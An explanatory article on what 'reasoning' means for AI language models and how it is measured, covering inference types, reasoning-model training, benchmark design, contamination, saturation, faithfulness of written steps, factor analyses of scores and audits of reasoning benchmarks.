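# Measuring AI reasoning: why the word is too broad, and which tasks show progress

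## What "reasoning" means in AI, and how it is tested

In artificial intelligence research, "reasoning" loosely means drawing new conclusions from available information. Researchers use the word for proving a theorem, diagnosing a patient, planning a journey and guessing why a web page will not load. Today they apply it mostly to large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train these models further to answer questions and carry out tasks. When a company announces that a new model reasons better than the last one, the evidence is usually a set of test scores. To interpret those scores, readers need to know which kind of reasoning the test requires and how the answers are scored.

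### Several abilities under one word

Philosophers usually sort inferences into deduction, induction and abduction. In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, if the library closes on Mondays and today is Monday, the library is closed. An induction relies on observed frequencies, and its conclusion is only likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of inferring that Louise, a Flemish college student, speaks both Dutch and French because 96 per cent of Flemish college students do.

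Abduction means inferring an explanation for something observed. If two friends, Tim and Harry, fall out badly and someone later sees them jogging together, the natural explanation is that they have made up. New facts can undo this conclusion, whereas no added premise can undo a valid deduction. If Tim and Harry once ran a business together and still have money to sort out, the jog is weak evidence of friendship. The border between abduction and induction is a bit fuzzy. Someone who has seen many gray elephants and no others may conclude that all elephants are gray from the count alone, or because that best explains the count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies the second as abduction.

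AI researchers also count planning and calculation as reasoning. Cooking a dinner so that the rice and the fish are ready at the same moment takes planning; splitting the restaurant bill five ways takes calculation. (Calculation is arguably a kind of deduction, though a system can follow an argument well and still slip on a long multiplication.)

Being good at one of these does not make a system good at the rest. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, pooled accuracy figures from three earlier studies that tested language models on more than one type of inference. Median accuracy was about 80% on deduction, 42.5% on abduction and 29% on induction. When they paired the results, most set-ups scored high on deduction but under 50% on abduction. The comparison is rough because the datasets differed and few experiments ran the same model in the same way on every type. The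 models are also older than the best of late 2026.

The order of difficulty also depends on the task. In *ARCHE* (2025), a test in which models extract the chain of reasoning latent in a text, OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored only about 40% on deductive steps, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 63.7% on abductive ones. (Those scores leave out steps in the wrong format, which flatters any model that often broke the format.)

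Abduction involves two tasks, coming up with explanations and choosing among them, and Salimi and colleagues also found a gap between models' performance on the two. On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases, the best model put the correct disease among its top three 98.7% of the time when it had a list of candidates to rank. The figure dropped to 63% when models had to come up with the diagnoses themselves. So "good at diagnosis" could mean two different abilities, depending on whether the test supplies the list.

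At the start of 2026, leading AI systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this uneven profile "jagged". People tend to learn to count objects before they can answer expert-level questions, so human intuition about which tasks are harder is a poor guide to what a model will get wrong.

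### What a "reasoning model" is

The label dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released a model called o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says o1 can write "a long internal chain of thought" before it responds. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps in text, like the working on a maths paper. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) recounts that a few worked examples in the prompt were already enough to make an ordinary language model write out its steps, which raised its scores in mathematics and logic. OpenAI added training aimed at the steps themselves.

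Toner describes that training in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. Developers start with an ordinary language model. They give it a problem, let it write a chain of thought and an answer, and check the answer. If the answer is right, they adjust the model to make similar chains more likely; if it is wrong, they make them less likely. They repeat this an enormous number of times. This method, called reinforcement learning, runs at that scale only where a computer can check the answers, since human graders are slow and expensive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives automatic checking as one reason the method became central to o1, DeepSeek-R1 and their successors.

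Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training best, because a program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one or run the code to see whether it works. Other tasks have definite answers that a computer can't easily check. Toner points out that a proposed route for making a chemical either works or fails, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem under strict constraints has no single right version, yet a computer can check many such constraints instantly.

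"Reasoning model" therefore describes how developers trained a model and what it does before answering. The label does not mean that a model has any of the abilities above. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which did so poorly on the deductive steps in *ARCHE*, are both reasoning models. The line between reasoning models and other language models has also blurred. Toner gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which could do more work before answering some questions than others.

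### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. A reasoning benchmark is one that its makers present as a test of reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits any benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task that stands in for that phenomenon, and the metric. For GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer questions such as "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many does the baker sell in all?" The metric is exact match, so only "18" earns the point. A model's score is the percentage of items it gets right.

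A model's score depends on how many tries it gets. Single-attempt accuracy, or "pass@1", is the score when the model gives one answer to each item. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. A headline could accurately give any of these figures as o1's score on the exam.

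A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software around it that provides tools (such as a calculator), memory and repeated attempts. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes one set-up for testing models on the benchmark of that name, in which they repair faults in real open-source software. The prompt states the problem, the tools available and the amount of text the model may use. It also tells the model to leave the project's own tests alone. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly reorganise the code, tests included, and still fail because the grading relies on the original tests. A few words in a prompt can therefore raise or lower a score for reasons that have little to do with skill at repairing software.

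A percentage score is hard to interpret on its own, so some benchmarks come with a human baseline, which is the score a particular group of people gets on the same tasks. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and o1 scored higher than they did. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve. A human baseline depends heavily on who the people were, how long they had and what they could look up. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers introducing benchmarks and found a comparison with people in only about a third of them.

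### When a score misleads

Contamination means that a test's questions, answers or close variants of them appear in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is an example, since its items come from public code that many AI developers also use for training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce, for some tasks, either the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem. OpenAI compares this to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

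A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that this had already happened to GSM8K and to MATH, another set of mathematics problems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance could produce. If R is the result, their index is exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the top scores get closer together. A gap half the size of its standard error gives 0.78, and they count anything from 0.7 up as high. By that measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined were highly saturated.

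Their index deliberately leaves out human scores because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and because two models can both exceed the human level and still differ widely. Saturation is not always a bad sign, since on a good test it may mean that models have mastered the task.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait like extraversion directly and have to rely on a questionnaire. GSM8K was meant to test reasoning, but a model also needs to understand the English and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates, which would remove the arithmetic from the test. They also note that the AIME uses numbers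 that are easy to handle because students take it without calculators, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

A benchmark's name can suggest a broader skill than its tasks test. Epoch AI concluded that SWE-bench Verified, which people cite as a measure of software engineering, tests whether AI can make simple edits to a codebase. That is useful to measure, but much narrower than software engineering. Based on the time estimates attached to the tasks, Epoch AI found that an experienced engineer could make 39% of the changes in under 15 minutes and another 52% in between 15 minutes and an hour.

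### What a Lean proof certifies

Mathematical reasoning can be tested without an answer key by asking for a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the statement being proved follows from the axioms and definitions, barring a bug in the checker or an extra axiom that someone added. Lean cannot check whether that statement matches the intended question, so someone who understands the problem has to compare the two. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may become a different claim, possibly one with an easy proof. Nguyen observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that formal checking is generally confined to settings where people can specify precisely what would count as correct. They can do that for a theorem, but hardly for the best explanation of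 a patient's symptoms.

### What makes a good milestone

A benchmark produces a percentage, whereas a milestone is a single stated achievement that other people can check, such as beating the world chess champion or proving a previously unproved theorem. A milestone needs a definition clear enough that people agree on whether a system has met it. It should also bear on something important, such as a capability that earlier systems lacked or a real effect on science or the economy.

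A test should also measure reasoning itself, not a proxy for it. Chess was long used as a proxy for thinking because it seemed to require thought and the result is easy to score. Then search programs came to play it superbly without anything one would call general reasoning. The bar exam works tolerably well for people, since a person who passes usually has the other skills a lawyer needs. But GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could pass it and still lose track of a long argument or make up facts.

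The milestone should also be impossible to meet by a trick. In 1984, a book by a program named Racter was published, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. It would have met the milestone "a machine writes a published book", although it found readers mainly because a computer had written it. Similarly, a journal might print a minor theorem because an AI found it. A milestone in mathematics therefore needs a condition such as acceptance on the merits by a selective journal. A series of results across several fields would also be stronger evidence than a single result, which might be a fluke.

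These demands conflict. Chess and exams became proxies because they are easy to score, and real work mostly isn't. Real work also changes once machines can do it. Suppose the milestone is to fix half of the open bugs in public software. Once AI can fix the easy ones, someone will use it to do so, and the bugs that remain will be the hard ones. Fixing half of them will then be much harder than it would have been a few years earlier.

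The idea of intelligence has shifted in a similar way. The funding proposal for a 1956 workshop gave artificial intelligence its name but did not define intelligence. According to Nguyen, each research programme then judged progress by its own tasks, and what counted as intelligence changed as systems succeeded at things that had looked difficult. AI enthusiasts complain, sometimes fairly, that sceptics keep changing the criteria once systems meet them. But with chess, people had also learned that one can play extremely well without the general ability they had assumed it required.

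## Definitions of reasoning, and whether it is one ability

Chess shows that a definition of reasoning should specify what a system must do besides give the right answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) offers such a definition. Other researchers prefer to drop the word and test a list of narrower abilities. The choice between these approaches depends partly on whether models that do well at one kind of reasoning also do well at the others.

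### Reasoning as search

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search for intermediate ideas that connect the ideas in a question to those in its answer. They find the same thought in John Locke, who wrote in the seventeenth century that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it has to look for others that link them.

Let x be the question. The first move produces a state s₁ = f₁(x), which holds whatever the system has worked out so far. The next produces s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on up to sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁). The system stops at the first state that passes the test H(x, sₖ) = 1, which means that it has reached its goal. This process is a search only if each move depends on the state before it and the number of steps, k, depends on the question. For example, someone looking for lost keys decides where to look next from what has turned up so far, and stops on finding them. Following a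 recipe also takes many steps, but it isn't a search because the steps are the same every time.

A system can also answer correctly without searching. Nwadike and colleagues call it memorisation when a model reproduces text it has seen, almost word for word. They use "comprehension" narrowly, for answers that come from learned associations. A model can still give these answers when the question is rephrased, and it needs no chain of steps to reach them.

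They illustrate each with a question from an existing benchmark. One item in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, asks which fallacy treats a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which someone who had never seen the term could hardly work out. For comprehension, they use an item about Sammy, who wants to go where the people are. The options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas", and the link between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the right one.

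Their example of reasoning describes a special education programme that improved young children's chances at school. A report concludes that a similar programme would help all children, and the reader has to find the flaw. The correct option is that, unknown to the investigators, many of the children studied had already had some other education. To find it, the reader has to understand the claim and then try out several ways it might fail.

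The sorting is less firm than the examples suggest, because the same question can test reasoning in one model and memory in another. Similarly, someone who has done a hundred exercises in spotting flawed studies may see this flaw at a glance, without having to search for it. Nwadike and colleagues make much the same point about contamination. A model that has seen three school-style word problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, but after 10,000 of them it may solve the next by something closer to muscle memory. If the test question itself was in the training data, the model may only need to recall it.

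### Why one pass through a network is not enough

A language model writes its output in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, a step called a forward pass. The stack has the same number of layers for easy and hard questions.

A network of fixed depth can carry out only a fixed sequence of operations, which is a problem for search. Imagine a row of boxes in which each box holds a note giving the number of the next one to open, except the last box on the trail, which holds a prize. Each note is needed to find the next, so a longer trail takes more steps, and the network has no way to keep going until it finds the prize. Nwadike and colleagues rely here on proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that, under certain assumptions about numerical precision, a forward pass can compute only what lies in a class called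 TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. Searches of unlimited length are not expected to be among them.

A model can get round the limit set by its fixed stack of layers by writing out its steps. It reads its own earlier tokens when it produces the next one, so it can record its progress and continue from there. In an idealised setting, a model that may write t tokens before it answers can simulate any computation of t steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Nwadike and colleagues add that the model must be free to choose how many steps to write, because a chain of thought that always has five steps has the same limit as the stack of layers.

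The argument concerns problems that can grow without bound, so it does not rule out all reasoning within a forward pass. A deep network may have enough layers to follow a trail of three boxes, for example. Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can happen internally, and compare the case to Stephen Hawking. His loss of speech did not affect his ability to reason, but it would have hidden his reasoning from others if he had had no other way to communicate. They favour written steps because outsiders can inspect them, whereas the developers of many leading models do not share the models' internal workings.

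### Grading the steps as well as the answer

If reasoning is a process, a correct final answer is weak evidence of it. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want researchers to grade the steps too, and to say how strong their evidence is. At the lowest level of evidence, a study reports only whether the answers were right, as most benchmark scores do. At the second level, it also publishes the model's working, but nobody has tested it. At the third level, somebody checks the steps, preferably with a program that can redo the arithmetic or verify a proof. Where no such program exists, another language model can grade the steps against a written standard, though Nwadike and colleagues count that as weaker evidence.

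They suggest two scores for this. The step validity rate is the average share of correct steps per problem. The verified solution rate is the share of problems in which every step is correct. Suppose a model solves two problems, one with four correct steps out of four and the other with four out of five. Its step validity rate is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9, but its verified solution rate is only 0.5. The difference matters if someone builds on the working, since one wrong step may make later steps wrong.

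The most serious objection to grading a model's reasoning steps is that correct steps may have had nothing to do with its answer. The model might reach an answer first and then write a plausible justification. Nwadike and colleagues cite several studies in support of this objection, including experiments in which researchers shortened a model's stated reasoning or put errors into it. The answer often stayed the same.

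They measure the problem by changing a step in the working and checking whether the answer changes with it. For the earlier question about the baker's loaves, the working should show that half of 12 is 6 and that the total is 18. If a researcher changes the 6 to an 8, a model that is using its working should answer 20. If it still answers 18, the written step probably did not produce the answer. They call this dependence of the answer on the working faithfulness, and propose to report how often such changes have the expected effect.

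They also cite Zaman and Srivastava, who defend written reasoning and argue that many faithfulness tests are too strict because they require a model to mention everything that influenced it. This is a fair point, since people also leave things out of their explanations. But it means that grading a model's steps mostly shows whether its argument is sound. Finding out whether the model reached its answer by those steps requires running faithfulness tests on that model.

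Another objection is that the process doesn't matter much if the result is good. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) look at what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. This seems right for a new result. If a model finds a correct proof of an unproved theorem, the theorem is proved, even if the model tried thousands of bad ideas along the way. The disagreement nearly disappears with a formal proof, because the steps are the answer and a computer checks all of them. Grading the process matters more on an exam with a published answer key, where a model could have got the right answer from memory.

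Even Burnell and colleagues' definition of reasoning depends partly on the process used to reach a result. It adds that "automatic pattern matching" would not normally count, a rule that seems hard to apply from results alone.

### Replacing the word with a list

Burnell and colleagues treat reasoning as one of ten faculties that make up general intelligence. The others are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, such as noticing a mistake), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. They divide reasoning into five types, which are deductive, inductive, abductive, analogical and mathematical. They put some of what people often call reasoning under other faculties, with planning under executive functions and the ability to come up with new scientific hypotheses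 under problem solving.

Under the framework, a system would take private tests of each faculty, and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would take the same tests. The resulting profile would show what percentage of those adults the system outperformed on each of the ten faculties. So far this is a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of the framework, lists the five faculties for which good tests are scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these faculties.

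Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had already scored real models on a different list of ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. The score for "on-the-spot reasoning", which means solving unfamiliar problems, rose from 0 to 7. Both models scored 0 for storing new long-term memories.

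*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of definitions of AGI, points out that a fixed list of domains stops anyone from picking the favourable ones after seeing the results. It also notes that covering many domains is different from coping with new conditions within each, and that the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

Unlike the first two lists, the third describes questions first and then models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that rates how much a question demands on 18 scales. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each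 scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on several scales. Its ratings agreed closely with those that five people settled on for a sample of the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, based on questions that have no higher rating on any other scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, and its accuracy on the questions used to calculate that figure was 62%. Adding many more of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its accuracy at each level would not change.

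Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands also gives a simple way to explain failures. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands more than the model's ability on the second scale. An average score wouldn't show which ability was too low.

The three lists disagree about where reasoning ends:

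| Ability | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Logical reasoning |
| Induction | Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction |
| Planning | Executive functions | On-the-spot reasoning | No scale of its own |
| Understanding other minds | Social cognition | On-the-spot reasoning | Mind modelling and social cognition |
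| Mathematics | Reasoning and problem solving | Mathematical ability | Quantitative reasoning, plus knowledge of formal sciences |

A model that improved only at planning would count as a better reasoner under Hendrycks and colleagues' list but not under Burnell and colleagues'. Researchers also disagree about how closely to follow human psychology. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of their marks to speed and another tenth to working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a short time. Zhou and colleagues think neither concept reveals much about an AI system.

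### What people infer from the word

The strongest reason to prefer a list is that the single word leads people to expect several abilities at once. If a friend describes a new colleague as a sharp reasoner, we expect the colleague to be good with a complicated contract and probably to have a decent memory. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, warns that people carry such expectations over to language models. The expectations have some support in people, because these abilities tend to go together, but researchers have to find out whether the same is true in models.

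In some cases they clearly don't. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a 7 for reasoning but a 4 for working memory and a 0 for storing new memories. Those scores are over a year old, but newer models are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right with a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently, over repeated attempts and close variants of the same question, their average fell to 85.8%.

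Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception, where more time to reason helped much less than it did with text. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues more broadly that AI does not "reason" as humans do.

Freiesleben wants researchers to write down what the word "reasoning" implies before they build a test, rather than give up the word. They would do this with a nomological network, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. It maps how an ability should relate to particular tasks and to other abilities. For reasoning, the map might include sequence puzzles and syllogisms as tasks, a positive link to working memory, and no link to emotional intelligence. On this view, the links are part of what "reasoning" means, so two researchers with different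 maps are using the word in different senses.

The next step is to build a test for each task and see whether the scores match the map of how abilities relate. If reasoning and working memory are unrelated in models, either the tests are bad or the map is wrong for models, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would suspect the tests first, since AI researchers have only recently begun to check their tests the way psychologists do.

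### What correlations can show

The main argument for treating reasoning as one ability is that test scores tend to rise and fall together. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores do so. It is 1 if they move in perfect step and 0 if they have no linear relationship. In people, scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, and many psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called g. If models' scores show the same pattern, the single word "reasoning" may be good enough.

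Psychologists look for two patterns in such correlations. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability correlate strongly with each other. Discriminant validity means that they correlate less with tests of other abilities. Suppose that researchers gave many models two tests of deduction and two of planning, and got these correlations (the figures are invented):

| | Deduction A | Deduction B | Planning A | Planning B |
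|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction A | 1 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Deduction B | 0.81 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Planning A | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Planning B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 1 |

The two tests in each pair correlate at 0.81, which is good convergent validity. Deduction tests correlate with planning tests at only 0.32, which gives some reason to treat deduction and planning as separate abilities. If all the correlations between different tests were 0.81, a single general ability would explain the scores just as well as two separate ones.

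A latent-factor model expresses this idea as an equation, x = Lf + e. Here x is the list of an AI model's test scores, and f is the list of its hidden abilities, called factors. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test reflects each factor, and e is the part of each score that comes from something specific to that test, such as confusing instructions.

The table above fits a model with two factors. Each test has a loading of 0.9 on its own factor and 0 on the other, and the factors correlate at 0.4. If the scores are standardized, the correlation between the two deduction tests is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The correlation between a deduction test and a planning test is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 0.32. Researchers work backward from the correlations, looking for the factors and loadings that best reproduce them.

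A strong correlation between two tests can mislead because a third factor may affect both scores. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, much as older children do better than younger ones at both spelling and long jump. If model size correlates at 0.7 with each of two tests and nothing else connects them, the tests will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Second, a correlation shows whether models keep the same order from one test to another, and it ignores how high the scores are. If three models score 70, 80 and 90 on deduction and 10, 20 and 30 on planning, the correlation is 1, even though all three plan poorly. So a general factor could justify the claim that one model reasons better than another, but it would not justify inferring a particular skill from a high score on something else, which is what worries Freiesleben.

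### What the studies of real scores found

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up the properties of objects in a list. The lowest was 0.11, between judging whether a statement about sports is plausible and working out who is lying in a puzzle. Every correlation was positive, which gives some support to the view that reasoning is one ability, but they varied a great deal, which gives some support to the view that it is several.

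After Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains part of the pattern but not most of it. The number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale, because models of the same size may have been trained on very different amounts of text.

Earlier studies summarised by Kearns also found that models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. In 2023 Ryan Burnell, who later led the DeepMind paper, and three co-authors found an average correlation of 0.56 across 29 models, and identified three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models. They could explain the scores with a general factor, which accounted for about two-thirds of the variation, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and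 specialist knowledge. They had first tried to group the tests according to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues also use, but could not get an acceptable fit.

Kearns argues that such a general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In a standard latent-factor model of the 19 tasks, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns then built a factor model that included the size of the AI models and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve, starting near chance, rising with size and then leveling off. This produced three smaller factors instead of the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

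The thesis's own results cast doubt on that reading. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve without size, the factors came out almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the dominant factor broke up mainly because of the curve. Including size did improve the fit on two measures that penalise needless complexity. Kearns's approach also predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

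The three factors do not match the philosophers' categories either. The first is strongest in counting objects and reading simple formulas. The second includes logical deduction, but it is stronger in detecting sarcasm and judging causes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and involves tracking changes over many steps, such as when people keep swapping objects. If these factors are real, "deductive reasoning" may be a poor name for any single thing that varies between models. However, all the tasks were multiple-choice, and the leaderboard that supplied the scores closed in March 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 might show a different pattern.

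Zhou and colleagues raise a more general problem with this kind of study: the factors depend on which models are in the sample. The population of language models changes every few months, much faster than human populations do, and the factors researchers extract from it have changed too. ADeLe avoids this problem by working out each model's abilities from that model's results alone.

Among the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues examined, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models trained to write a long chain of thought did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, abstraction and, more surprisingly, modelling other minds. This is hard to reconcile with a single general ability, because one change in training can raise some abilities much more than others. It also suggests that several of the things people call reasoning improve together.

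The study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, also offers an explanation for why researchers have long disagreed about whether AI can reason, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The two sides often used tests that demanded very different levels of the same abilities. A model with an ability of 3 in logical reasoning will pass most tests at level 2 and fail most at level 4, and either result could be reported as "AI reasoning".

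## What audits of reasoning benchmarks have found

When two tests of the same ability give opposite results, it makes sense to check the tests. Researchers have done so in several ways and found some faults that make models look better than they are and others that make them look worse.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues carried out the broadest audit. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts reviewed those by hand, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each, such as how the makers had defined the ability being tested and chosen their test items.

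Of the benchmarks reviewed, 78.2% came with a definition of the ability they were meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. That leaves about two in five benchmarks with a definition that most researchers would accept. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of the others can't easily tell whether a two-point lead is due to luck. Just over half the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability.

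Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability, test only that ability, and choose items that represent the whole task. They should also admit the limits of reused questions, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, study the errors models make, and explain why the test measures what they claim. Studying errors may be the most useful, because if models fail a logic test by putting the answer in the wrong format, the score is weak evidence of their logical ability.

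The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers separately coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

### Small changes to the questions

Even on a well-defined test, a model can score higher because it has seen the questions before. Bean and colleagues note that models did markedly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, probably because of contamination (the presence of test questions in training data).

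In 2024 a team at Apple tested this more systematically in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned GSM8K questions into templates so that a program could change the names and numbers without changing the reasoning. A baker who sold 12 loaves in the morning might now sell 14. All the models did worse when the numbers changed. The team also added irrelevant remarks, for example that three of the loaves were slightly burnt. Scores then fell by up to 65%, and some models subtracted the number in the remark.

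Those models are now old, but newer ones still lose some ground when a question changes slightly. On Humanity's First Exam, the test of questions that people find easy, the best models lost more than ten points when they had to succeed repeatedly and on close variants too. (Part of that fall comes from the repetition, so it is not a direct comparison with the Apple result.)

### Bigger puzzles and the limit on output

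Researchers can also make a puzzle bigger without changing its rules. Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs need 7 moves and 15 discs need 32,767. Reasoning models solved the small versions and failed completely beyond a certain size. The team concluded that the models' reasoning breaks down when problems are complex enough.

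Lawsen replied that the length of a model's answer is limited and a list of tens of thousands of moves may not fit, so a model could have the right method and still run out of room. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. These puzzles require pairs of people to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together, and six pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. The Apple team had counted failures on the unsolvable puzzles against the models, so a model that correctly identified a puzzle as impossible would have scored zero.

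The point about impossible puzzles is right, but it affects only the larger versions of one puzzle. The effect of the output limit is harder to judge, because a model might fail well before reaching the limit. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the puzzles are easy to describe and that reasoning models can write programs that solve them. Someone who writes a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi arguably understands it better than someone who copies out a thousand moves. But the puzzles do test another skill, which is carrying out a long procedure without mistakes.

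### How far ahead a model has to look

Rameshkumar and colleagues wanted problems that become harder without requiring very long answers. They asked models to find a route through a network and measured difficulty by "lookahead", the number of rounds of search needed to identify the correct first step.

Suppose one-way roads connect six numbered towns: 5 to 4, 5 to 3, 4 to 1, 3 to 6 and 2 to 3. A traveller wants to get from town 5 to town 6 and can start toward 4 or 3. Choosing correctly requires looking two roads ahead, to see that 3 leads to 6 while 4 leads only to 1, so the lookahead is 2. If town 5 had only one road out, the lookahead would be 1 however far away the goal was, because the first step could not be wrong.

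By this measure, an existing test was easier than it looked. On the "hard" part of NLGraph, a benchmark of network problems, o3-mini found a correct route 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96%. Those networks have at least 26 points, but Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated that the average lookahead is at most about 1.8. They then made 2,220 new problems, most with lookaheads from 2 to 800.

The reasoning models stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than ordinary language models did, but their accuracy fell sharply at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200 and eventually reached zero. The drop came sooner when more roads led out of the starting point. The team could afford to test OpenAI's larger o3 on only a few problems. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it got 10% right when there were two roads to choose from and none when there were more.

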